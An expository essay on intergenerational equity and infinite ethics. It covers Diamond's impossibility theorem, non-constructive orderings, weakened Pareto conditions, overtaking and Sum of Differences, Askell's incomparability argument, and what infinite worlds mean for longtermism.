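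The intervals for different values of p never overlap. Take p = 0.3 and q = 0.45.

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | 4/5 |
| x(0.3) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y(0.3) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y(0.3) after swapping 1 and 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
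| x(0.45) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Under equal treatment, swapping generations 1 and 2 in y(0.3) leaves its score unchanged. Nobody is worse off in x(0.45) than in the swapped stream, and generation 7 is better off, as are infinitely many later generations whose fractions lie between 0.3 and 0.45. So x(0.45) scores higher than y(0.3), and the whole interval for 0.45 lies above the one for 0.3. The same argument works for any two values.

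Every interval contains at least one fraction, and intervals that do not overlap cannot share one. There are only as many fractions as whole numbers, but the numbers between 0 and 1 are uncountable, meaning no list can include them all. So there cannot be a separate interval for each of these numbers, and the scores cannot exist.

Diamond's theorem follows as a corollary, because a continuous complete ordering with strong Pareto always has a social welfare function. An ordering without a social welfare function can still rank every pair of streams, but a planner who uses it cannot score each policy and pick the highest, as economists do with discounted sums.

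Crespo, Nuñez and Rincón–Zapatero (2009), in *On the impossibility of representing infinite utility streams*, proved that no social welfare function can treat generations equally and satisfy even a weaker Pareto condition that may disregard gains to finitely many generations.

### Orderings that nobody can write down

Svensson's use of the axiom of choice left open whether anyone could find an explicit ordering. Fleurbaey and Michel conjectured in 2003 that nobody could. Lauwers and the economist William Zame confirmed the conjecture independently, by different methods.

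Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, showed that any complete ordering with equal treatment and strong Pareto is non-measurable. For example, if two streams are generated by fair coin tosses, one per generation, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the probability that the first stream is at least as good as the second is undefined.

To see why, suppose there were an answer. Equal treatment means that reordering finitely many tosses never affects which stream is better. By the Hewitt–Savage law, the probability that one stream is better than the other is therefore either 0 or 1. The two streams are built in the same way, so each is equally likely to be the better one. These probabilities cannot both be 1, so both are 0. Two random streams are then equally good with probability 1, so some stream z is exactly as good as almost every other.

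Reversing the first toss in each stream that is as good as z gives a new set of streams, which also makes up almost all streams because the coin is fair. But strong Pareto makes each new stream better or worse than the original, so none of them is as good as z. This contradicts the finding that almost all streams are as good as z. Zame proved the same result for welfare levels between 0 and 1 with weak Pareto in place of strong Pareto.

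The logician Robert Solovay showed in 1970 that the usual axioms of set theory, with dependent choice in place of the stronger axiom of choice, are compatible with every set of real numbers being measurable. Dependent choice allows an endless sequence of selections, each of which may depend on the one before. It is enough for almost all of formal economics and classical analysis, according to Zame, but it does not suffice to prove that an ordering like Svensson's exists. Even with the full axiom of choice, nobody can define a ranking by a formula and then prove that it is complete, treats generations equally and satisfies weak Pareto.

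Lauwers's 2010 theorem covers complete orderings of streams of 0s and 1s that treat generations equally. Beyond that, it assumes only that a stream ranks higher if infinitely many generations gain and nobody loses. Any such ordering yields a "non-Ramsey set", a collection of infinite sets of whole numbers such that every infinite set of whole numbers has some infinite subsets in the collection and others outside it. Nobody can construct such a collection explicitly.

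Lauwers concludes that Svensson's proof "contributes almost nothing" to the question of how to rank streams. That is fair as a comment on practical guidance, since a planner cannot consult an ordering that nobody can specify. But the proof does show that equal treatment and strong Pareto are compatible. It also shows that an explicit rule that satisfies both conditions but ranks only some pairs can be extended to more pairs without contradiction.

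The first theorem in Zame's paper is false. It states that any ranking that treats generations equally puts one stream strictly above the other in almost no pairs. If this were true, completeness would be nearly worthless, since a complete ordering would rank almost every pair as equally good. In a correction under the same title, Greinecker and Nielsen give a counterexample. They change Svensson's construction slightly, so that two streams are equally good only if one is a finite rearrangement of the other. The probability of this is zero for two random streams. Greinecker and Nielsen's ordering therefore ranks almost every pair strictly, and it satisfies equal treatment and strong Pareto.

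The mistake concerns inner measure, which is the largest probability of any measurable subset of a set. Zame correctly showed that the set of pairs in which the first stream is better has inner measure zero, and so does the set in which the second is better. He then inferred that the union of the two sets also has inner measure zero. This inference is valid for measurable sets, but two non-measurable sets with inner measure zero can together fill the whole space. In the counterexample, the two sets fill the space except for a set of probability zero.

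Greinecker and Nielsen explain that the error does not affect Zame's other theorems, on non-measurability and explicit description. The proofs of these theorems use the faulty step only after assuming, for the sake of contradiction, that the ordering is measurable, and the step is valid under that assumption.

### Weaker versions of Pareto

The remaining way to keep equal treatment and completeness is to weaken Pareto so that fewer gains count as improvements. Weak Pareto, which applies only when every generation gains, is still too strong to allow continuity in the sup metric. Lauwers credits this result to Fleurbaey and Michel.

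An extension of Diamond's method shows how equal treatment, continuity and weak Pareto conflict. Let x list all the fractions between 0 and 1, one per generation. Let y raise generation 1 half of the way from its level to 1, generation 2 a quarter of the way, generation 3 an eighth, and so on. By weak Pareto, y is better than x. But finite rearrangements of x can come as close to y as one likes. The first thousand generations can each get almost exactly their new level from a chain of later generations, each of which drops by a tiny amount, and everyone after the thousandth gains almost nothing in y. Since equal treatment makes each rearrangement exactly as good as x, continuity implies that y is no better than x.

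The argument depends on gains that shrink towards zero, so it fails for uniform Pareto, which applies only if every generation gains at least some fixed amount. Uniform Pareto is compatible with equal treatment and continuity, since ranking streams by the greatest lower bound of their welfare levels or by their long-run average satisfies all three. Pivato and Fleurbaey's survey *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics* (2024) lists averaging rules and rules that focus on the worst-off among its positive results.

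The long-run average is the number that the average welfare of the first n generations approaches as n grows. For (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) it is 1/2. It is also the limit of the discounted sum, with weights scaled to add up to 1, as the discount factor approaches 1. Nakamura proves that, for streams that have such an average, ranking by it is the only complete ordering that satisfies uniform Pareto, equal treatment, continuity and two further conditions:

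- One-generation additivity: adding the same amount to the same generation in two streams does not change their ranking.
- Mean consistency: cut both streams off after n generations and continue each for ever at its average so far. If the first is at least as good as the second for every large enough n, the original streams have the same ranking.

Equal treatment and one-generation additivity together imply that transferring utility between generations leaves a stream equally good. For example, the streams (0.6, 0.4, ...) and (0.5, 0.5, ...) agree at all later levels. Adding 0.1 to generation 2 in both gives (0.6, 0.5, ...) and (0.5, 0.6, ...), which are equally good because they differ only by a swap. By additivity, the original streams must be equally good.

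If transfers between generations are neutral and the ranking is continuous, a gain to a single generation doesn't make a stream better. The stream (1, 0, 0, ...) is as good as (1/2, 1/2, 0, ...), as good as four generations at 1/4, and so on. These streams approach (0, 0, 0, ...), so (1, 0, 0, ...) is no better than (0, 0, 0, ...). The same holds for gains to any finite number of generations. A stream in which the first million generations have 0 and all later ones have 1 has an average of 1, the same as if everyone had 1. A planner who ranked streams by their average would have no reason to help those million generations, even if doing so made no one else worse off. This rule neglects every finite period, whereas discounting neglects the distant future. Breaking ties in favour of a stream that is better for some generation and worse for none would restore strong Pareto, but by Diamond's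 theorem the ranking would no longer be continuous.

Some streams have no long-run average. If one generation has 1, the next two have 0, the next four have 1, the next eight have 0, and so on, the running average swings for ever between about 1/3 and 2/3. A planner can still rank all bounded streams by an explicit rule, such as comparing the lowest level to which each running average keeps returning. The planner may also want full additivity, which means that adding the same stream to both sides of a comparison never changes the ranking. Nakamura proves that suitable rules exist, but the proof relies on the axiom of choice, and whether this can be avoided is an open question. Such a rule is continuous and gives every stream a score, but the scores may be impossible to calculate.

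A planner who gives up continuity but still wants a numerical score has other options. The possible welfare levels determine how strong a Pareto condition the score can satisfy while still treating generations equally. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto*, which Ram Sewak Dubey and Giorgio Laguzzi completed in October 2026, fills a gap in a series of results on this question. In each row of the table, a gain counts only if no generation loses.

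| Condition | Who must gain | Sets of welfare levels that allow a score |
|---|---|---|
| Strong Pareto | At least one generation | None with two or more levels |
| Upper asymptotic Pareto | A group whose share of the first n generations keeps returning to some positive level | None with two or more levels |
| Asymptotic density-one Pareto | A group whose share of the first n generations approaches 100% | Finite sets only |
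| Almost weak Pareto | All but finitely many generations | Sets with no copy of the integers |
| Weak Pareto | Every generation | Sets with no copy of the integers |
| Uniform Pareto | Every generation, by a fixed amount | Any set between 0 and 1 |

A copy of the integers is a set of levels that rises in steps, like ..., −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, ..., with no lowest or highest member. The set {0, 1} contains no such copy, but the interval [0, 1] does, for instance ..., 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, .... So a score that satisfies equal treatment and almost weak Pareto exists for welfare levels {0, 1} but not for [0, 1].

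For {0, 1}, Dubey and Laguzzi's method amounts to counting the generations at 0 and preferring the stream with fewer. One can give a stream with k zeros a score of 1/(1 + k), and a stream with infinitely many zeros a score of 0. With more levels, the method compares the numbers of generations at the lowest level, then at the next lowest if those are equal, and so on. The rule is explicit and satisfies both unrestricted anonymity and Koopmans's stationarity. Fleurbaey and Michel's example shows why this cannot work on [0, 1]. That interval contains a set of levels ordered like the integers, so every generation can move up one step while the stream as a whole keeps exactly the same levels.

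If the possible utility levels contain a copy of the integers, no numerical score satisfies both equal treatment and almost weak Pareto. *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* shows that complete orderings satisfying both conditions still exist, but all of them are non-constructive. An explicit complete ordering that satisfies both is therefore available exactly when a numerical score is.

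Lauwers raises the possibility that welfare has a smallest meaningful unit, in which case [0, 1] would be an idealisation. On a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of a thousandth, the positive result applies, but the explicit rule ignores very large gains. It gives (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) the same score as (0, 0, 0, ...) because both have infinitely many generations at the lowest level, so raising half of all generations from the worst possible life to the best does not improve the score.

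## Ranking only some futures: infinite ethics and longtermism

Lauwers and Zame showed that nobody can specify a complete ordering that satisfies equal treatment and strong Pareto. A planner who wants both conditions and a usable rule must therefore leave some pairs of streams unranked. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, consider this a fairly strong argument for incompleteness. They object that an ordering nobody can describe would contain infinitely many separate judgements about what is better, with no principle to explain them.

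### Overtaking and Sum of Differences

*Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (Askell 2018) credits the overtaking criterion to the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker. Under this criterion, one stream is better than another if its running total is higher at every generation after some point, and the two are equally good if their running totals are the same from some point on. The criterion satisfies strong Pareto, because a gain to one generation raises every later running total. It also treats generations equally. For example, swapping the levels of generations 3 and 8 doesn't change the running total from generation 8 onwards.

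Tarsney and Wilkinson compare (0, 1, 1, 1, ...) with (1, 0, 0, 1, ...), which have the same levels from generation 4 onwards.

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| y | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Running total of x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Running total of y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Difference, x − y | −1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

From generation 3 onwards, the running total of x is always 1 higher than that of y, so x overtakes y. Tarsney and Wilkinson reach the same verdict with a principle they call Sum of Differences, which adds the numbers in the bottom row. The sum is 1, so x is better. Both streams have an infinite total, but the infinite part they share cancels out.

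Sum of Differences applies only if the order of addition cannot affect the result, so it cannot compare two streams when the total gains and total losses between them are both infinite. For example, it does not rank (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, ...) against (0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, ...), because the first stream is better by 1 in two of every three generations and worse by 1 in the third. The overtaking criterion ranks the first stream higher, because that stream's cumulative lead grows by 1 every three generations.

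Neither rule ranks (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) against (0, 1, 0, 1, ...). The differences are 1, −1, 1, −1, .... Adding them in order gives running sums of 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., while adding two gains for every loss gives infinity, and two losses for every gain gives minus infinity. A variant of overtaking called catching-up requires only that, after some point, one stream's running total is never lower than the other's. It ranks (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) higher only because the good generations come one place earlier. Lauwers's fixed step anonymity makes the two equally good. Leaving such a pair unranked at least avoids an arbitrary choice.

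### Persons or dates

All these rules compare the welfare of generations in date order. Philosophers have asked whether to attach welfare to persons or places instead of times, and they call these options different "locations" of value. Askell gives an example where this choice reverses the ranking. Suppose the same infinite set of people will exist whatever we do, but we can affect when they are born. Under policy A, three people are born in each generation, each with a lifetime welfare of 1. Under policy B, one person is born in each generation, with a lifetime welfare of 2. Policy A produces a higher total in every generation, 3 rather than 2, but policy B is better for every person.

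This example works only if the stream records each generation's total. If it records averages, as Lauwers says the standard model does, policy B is better in every generation too. The philosopher James Cain avoids this complication with a case in which people are immortal, so the population never changes. Infinitely many people are spread through space, and all begin happy except those inside a small sphere, who suffer. The sphere grows by a foot a year forever. At every date, infinitely many people are happy and only finitely many suffer. But the sphere eventually reaches each person, who then suffers for eternity. The alternative is a growing sphere of happiness in a world of suffering, which is worse at every date but better for every person.

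Most people who consider such cases favor ranking by persons, as does Askell. But people have no natural order, and the overtaking criterion's ranking depends on how we list them. If we list the people in (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, ...) differently, with two losers for every gainer, the ranking reverses. Sum of Differences does not depend on order, so it still works for persons, but it ranks fewer pairs.

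### Askell's incomparability argument

Askell argues that for persons the gaps are unavoidable and very common. The argument uses four premises:

- Pareto over persons: if two worlds contain the same people, and one world is better for some of them and worse for none, it is better.
- Transitivity, now for worlds instead of streams.
- Qualitativeness: a ranking cannot depend on which particular individuals occupy which roles.
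- The Permutation Principle: for any pair of worlds, there is a possible pair that is exactly alike except that people have exchanged roles.

We can apply the argument to (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) and (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) with people in place of generations. We call the odd-numbered people group A and divide the even-numbered people into two infinite groups, B and C. We then exchange the roles of A and B in both worlds.

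| World | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| w₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| w₃ (w₁ after the exchange) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| w₄ (w₂ after the exchange) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose that w₁ is at least as good as w₂. Then, by qualitativeness, w₃ is at least as good as w₄. But w₂ is better than w₃, because group C gains and nobody loses, and w₄ is better than w₁ for the same reason. Together, these comparisons imply that w₁ is better than itself, which is impossible, so w₁ is not at least as good as w₂. The same reasoning with the worlds reversed shows that w₂ is not at least as good as w₁. The two are therefore incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

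The result extends to pairs that look easy to rank. Suppose two worlds have no inhabitants in common. In one, 99 of every 100 people have a welfare of 1 and the rest have 0. In the other, the proportions are reversed. Both worlds have infinitely many people at each welfare level, and Askell proves that all such pairs are incomparable.

Incomparability also makes choices harder. In *On infinite ethics*, Carlsmith (2022) imagines a world with one person at every whole-number level of welfare, positive and negative. Following Pareto, someone pays a dollar to make everybody in it one unit better off. They then swap the improved world for one with different people but the same pattern of levels, which is incomparable to both earlier worlds, and swap that world for the original. Each swap seems permissible, but they end up with the original world and one dollar less. They could avoid the loss by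 refusing the last swap, but then they would treat one incomparable world as better than another without a reason.

### Giving up Pareto over persons

The main alternative is to reject Pareto over persons and rank worlds by how welfare is spread through space and time. Expansionism, which Askell considers one of the most promising theories of this kind, compares the total welfare inside a region that grows steadily around a starting point. One world is better than another if its total eventually stays higher, whatever the starting point. Expansionism ranks a world with densely packed happy lives above one where they are sparse, even if both contain infinitely many happy and unhappy people.

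Hong and Russell (2024), in *Paradoxes of Infinite Aggregation*, explain why someone might find rejecting Pareto attractive. If only the pattern of good and bad experiences matters, individual people have no special moral importance. On this view, raising everyone in Carlsmith's whole-number world by one unit is no improvement, because it leaves the pattern unchanged. Rejecting Pareto also resolves both Cain's case and Askell's puzzle. Pivato (2023), in *Population ethics in an infinite universe*, doubts that it means anything to be "the same person" in two very different worlds, and ranks worlds by average welfare across space and time. Like the long-run average, this ranking ignores any gain to finitely many people.

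Askell replies that the appeal of density comes from finite cases, where more happy lives per region mean a better chance of being happy. In infinite worlds this connection can fail. Suppose everyone who is happy in the dense world is also happy in the sparse one, along with infinitely many others. Someone who did not know which of these people they would be should then prefer the sparse world. Carlsmith also objects that expansionism implies that moving an infinite line of happy planets slightly closer together would outweigh any finite number of terrible worlds, although nobody on the planets would notice.

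When the same people exist either way, these objections seem to me stronger than the case against Pareto. But policies with long-term effects usually change who is born, and then Pareto over persons does not apply.

### The challenge to longtermism

Longtermism is the view that the value of present actions depends mainly on their effects on the far future. In the usual argument, as Tarsney and Wilkinson set it out, the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's welfare, weighted equally, and the value of a risky option is the expected value of that sum. The future may contain enormous numbers of people, so even a small change in their prospects can outweigh all of an action's effects today.

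This argument may fail if the future is infinite. Several leading cosmological theories imply that the universe contains infinitely many people. If the total is already infinite, saving even a billion lives does not raise it. A planner who only compares totals must conclude that no finite act makes the world better.

Carlsmith thinks this problem is manageable, since we can count the welfare that an act adds and ignore the total. Impossibility results are a deeper problem, because they show that we must give up some principles that seemed safe in finite ethics. For example, Pareto over persons contradicts unrestricted anonymity, the principle that any rearrangement leaves a world equally good. Many philosophers also hold that a person's position in space and time has no moral importance, and longtermists use this to argue against discounting. But expansionism makes position matter a great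 deal, so someone who accepts it can no longer appeal to complete neutrality about space and time.

This challenges the foundations of longtermism but does not show that it is false. Longtermists most need to deny that people matter more if they live sooner, and Carlsmith acknowledges that caring about the density of happy planets does not imply that claim. Finite equal treatment is enough for their argument, and it is compatible with Pareto. Carlsmith still favours helping civilisation reach a wise and technologically mature future, partly because it might then understand these problems better.

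Tarsney and Wilkinson reply with Sum of Differences. If an act affects only finitely many people, everyone else contributes zero to the sum, so we can reason as if only the affected people existed. Suppose one policy raises the welfare of ten people today by 1 each, and another does the same for a million people in a thousand years. The second policy is better by 999,990, whether or not the universe also contains infinitely many other people.

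They extend the principle to uncertain outcomes using probabilities. For each possible person and each level of welfare, they take the change a choice makes to the probability that the person has that level, multiply it by the level, and add up the results. This matters because our acts may have endless effects that we cannot foresee. Some physical theories predict that random fluctuations will keep producing conscious beings forever after the stars and galaxies have gone. A choice today might affect which of these beings appear, but we have no evidence that it makes any particular one more likely. The differences in probability are therefore zero, so the principle lets us ignore these effects.

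A forum essay, *Eternal Futures and Finite Agency*, objects that the idea of an "affectable" part of the universe does not fit eternalism, the view that past, present and future are equally real. But the principle compares what would happen under different choices, and an eternalist can accept that the future would have been different if we had acted differently. The objection therefore does not seem to undermine the reply.

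### Small chances of infinite effects

The reply depends on our affecting only finitely many people's prospects, and Tarsney and Wilkinson concede that this is not quite true. The speed of light and the eventual end of usable energy probably limit our influence to a finite region. But our descendants might learn to create new universes or run infinitely many computations that simulate minds, and we cannot give these possibilities a probability of exactly zero. An act that makes humanity more likely to survive this century also makes these outcomes slightly more likely. The hardest cases may therefore be the ones longtermists care about most.

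Some infinite effects are easy to compare. If each member of an infinite population would have a welfare of 1, raising the probability that the population exists from 50% to 51% adds 0.01 to the expected welfare of every possible member, which is an infinite gain in total. Such effects strengthen the case for longtermism, because they lie almost entirely in the far future and outweigh any finite benefit today. They also make longtermism more extreme, since even a tiny probability of an infinite gain would justify any finite sacrifice.

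Sum of Differences leaves the options unranked when they have certain other infinite effects. Suppose half of that population would have good lives at 1 and the other half bad lives at −1. Raising its probability by one percentage point adds 0.01 for infinitely many people and subtracts 0.01 for infinitely many others. Or suppose an infinite population will have welfare levels of either 2, 6, 2, 6, ... or 3, 4, 3, 4, ..., depending on which values its society inherits from ours. Making the 2, 6 pattern slightly more likely benefits half the people and harms the other half. It is not intuitively clear in either case which option is better.

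Someone who treats their own choices as evidence about other people's choices faces infinite effects even without new technology. In an infinite universe, infinitely many people may be in almost the same situation as a person deciding whether to donate to charity or go on holiday. If that person's donation is evidence that the others will donate too, it is also evidence that infinitely many lives will be saved and infinitely many holidays lost.

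Tarsney and Wilkinson conclude that if such gaps were widespread in real decisions, we should probably give up adding welfare impartially. The alternatives would mostly weaken longtermism. One is pure time preference, but this would not solve the problem by itself, because infinitely many people may exist at the same date in different places. Another is to ignore very small probabilities. Tarsney and Wilkinson think that every alternative has worse drawbacks than an incomplete form of totalism, though they admit that nobody yet knows its correct form. Their defence is convincing for acts with finite effects, but is still largely a hope for acts that might affect infinitely many people.

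### Infinite outcomes under risk

Risk creates a further conflict even when every outcome is easy to rank. Hong and Russell imagine a hotel with infinitely many guests, numbered 1, 2, 3, …, who can enjoy any finite amount of happiness. The owner has two options. Under "Equal and Risky", someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and if the first heads comes on toss n, every guest gets 2ⁿ units of happiness. Under "Unequal and Safe", guest n gets 2ⁿ units for certain.

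For each guest, the expected value of Equal and Risky is

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + ... = 1 + 1 + 1 + ...,

which is infinite. Unequal and Safe offers each guest only a finite amount. Equal and Risky therefore seems better for every guest, and so better overall. But consider what happens if the first heads comes on toss 3.

| Guest | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
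| Equal and Risky | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Unequal and Safe | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |

Under Unequal and Safe, the first two guests get 10 fewer units in total, but infinitely many others get at least 8 more each. By Sum of Differences, its outcome is therefore better. The same is true no matter when the first heads comes up, so Unequal and Safe is certain to turn out better.

This version needs unlimited happiness, whereas Diamond's levels lie between 0 and 1. Hong and Russell also have a version in which each person gets either a cake or nothing. Two infinite teams are each divided into cohorts of 2, 16, 512 and so on. In the first game, a coin toss selects one team, and the number of further tosses it takes to get heads determines which of its cohorts wins. In the second game, matching cohorts on both teams win, but heads must come one toss later than in the first game for a given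 cohort to win. Each person has the same chance of a cake in either game, yet the first game always gives out more cakes: 2 rather than none if heads comes on the first of these tosses, 16 rather than 4 if it comes on the second, and 512 rather than 32 if it comes on the third.

Hong and Russell generalise this into a theorem that covers many theories besides utilitarianism. A theory that treats people equally must reject one of two principles or accept a strange view of probability. The first principle is that two options are equally good if each person has the same prospects in both. The second is that an option certain to turn out better is better. Discounting avoids the conflict, but only by giving some people almost no weight. Tarsney and Wilkinson's probability principle leaves the hotel owner's two options unranked. It ranks the two cake games as equally good because everyone has the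 same chance in both, even though one game is certain to give out more cakes.

Ignoring small probabilities does not help. If a one-in-a-million chance counts for nothing, a lottery that gives a cake to one of a million people is no better for any of them than receiving nothing, even though one of them is certain to get the cake.

### What Diamond's theorem contributes

Unlike these problems, Diamond's theorem depends on continuity, and it applies to Sum of Differences even though that principle is incomplete. Every rearranged version of u falls short of v by a total of 1, so Sum of Differences ranks v higher by the same margin however close the streams come in the sup metric, which violates continuity.

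Longtermists who accept the usual argument for their view already have a reason to reject continuity in the sup metric. That argument assumes that small benefits to enough people can add up to something important, whereas the sup metric measures only the largest change for any one generation. So the theorem does not refute longtermism. It does not justify discounting either, since a planner who values equal treatment more than continuity can keep equal treatment and give up continuity.

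Some summaries overstate what the theorem proves. Askell states it correctly, including its continuity assumption, but later conflates it with Basu and Mitra's result on social welfare functions, which does not need continuity.

*Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes finite equal treatment from the unrestricted kind, but presents its theorems as proof that finding a suitable ordering is impossible. Svensson's orderings satisfy both of the post's basic conditions, weak Pareto and finite equal treatment. However, no ordering that satisfies both can be continuous in the sup metric or described explicitly.
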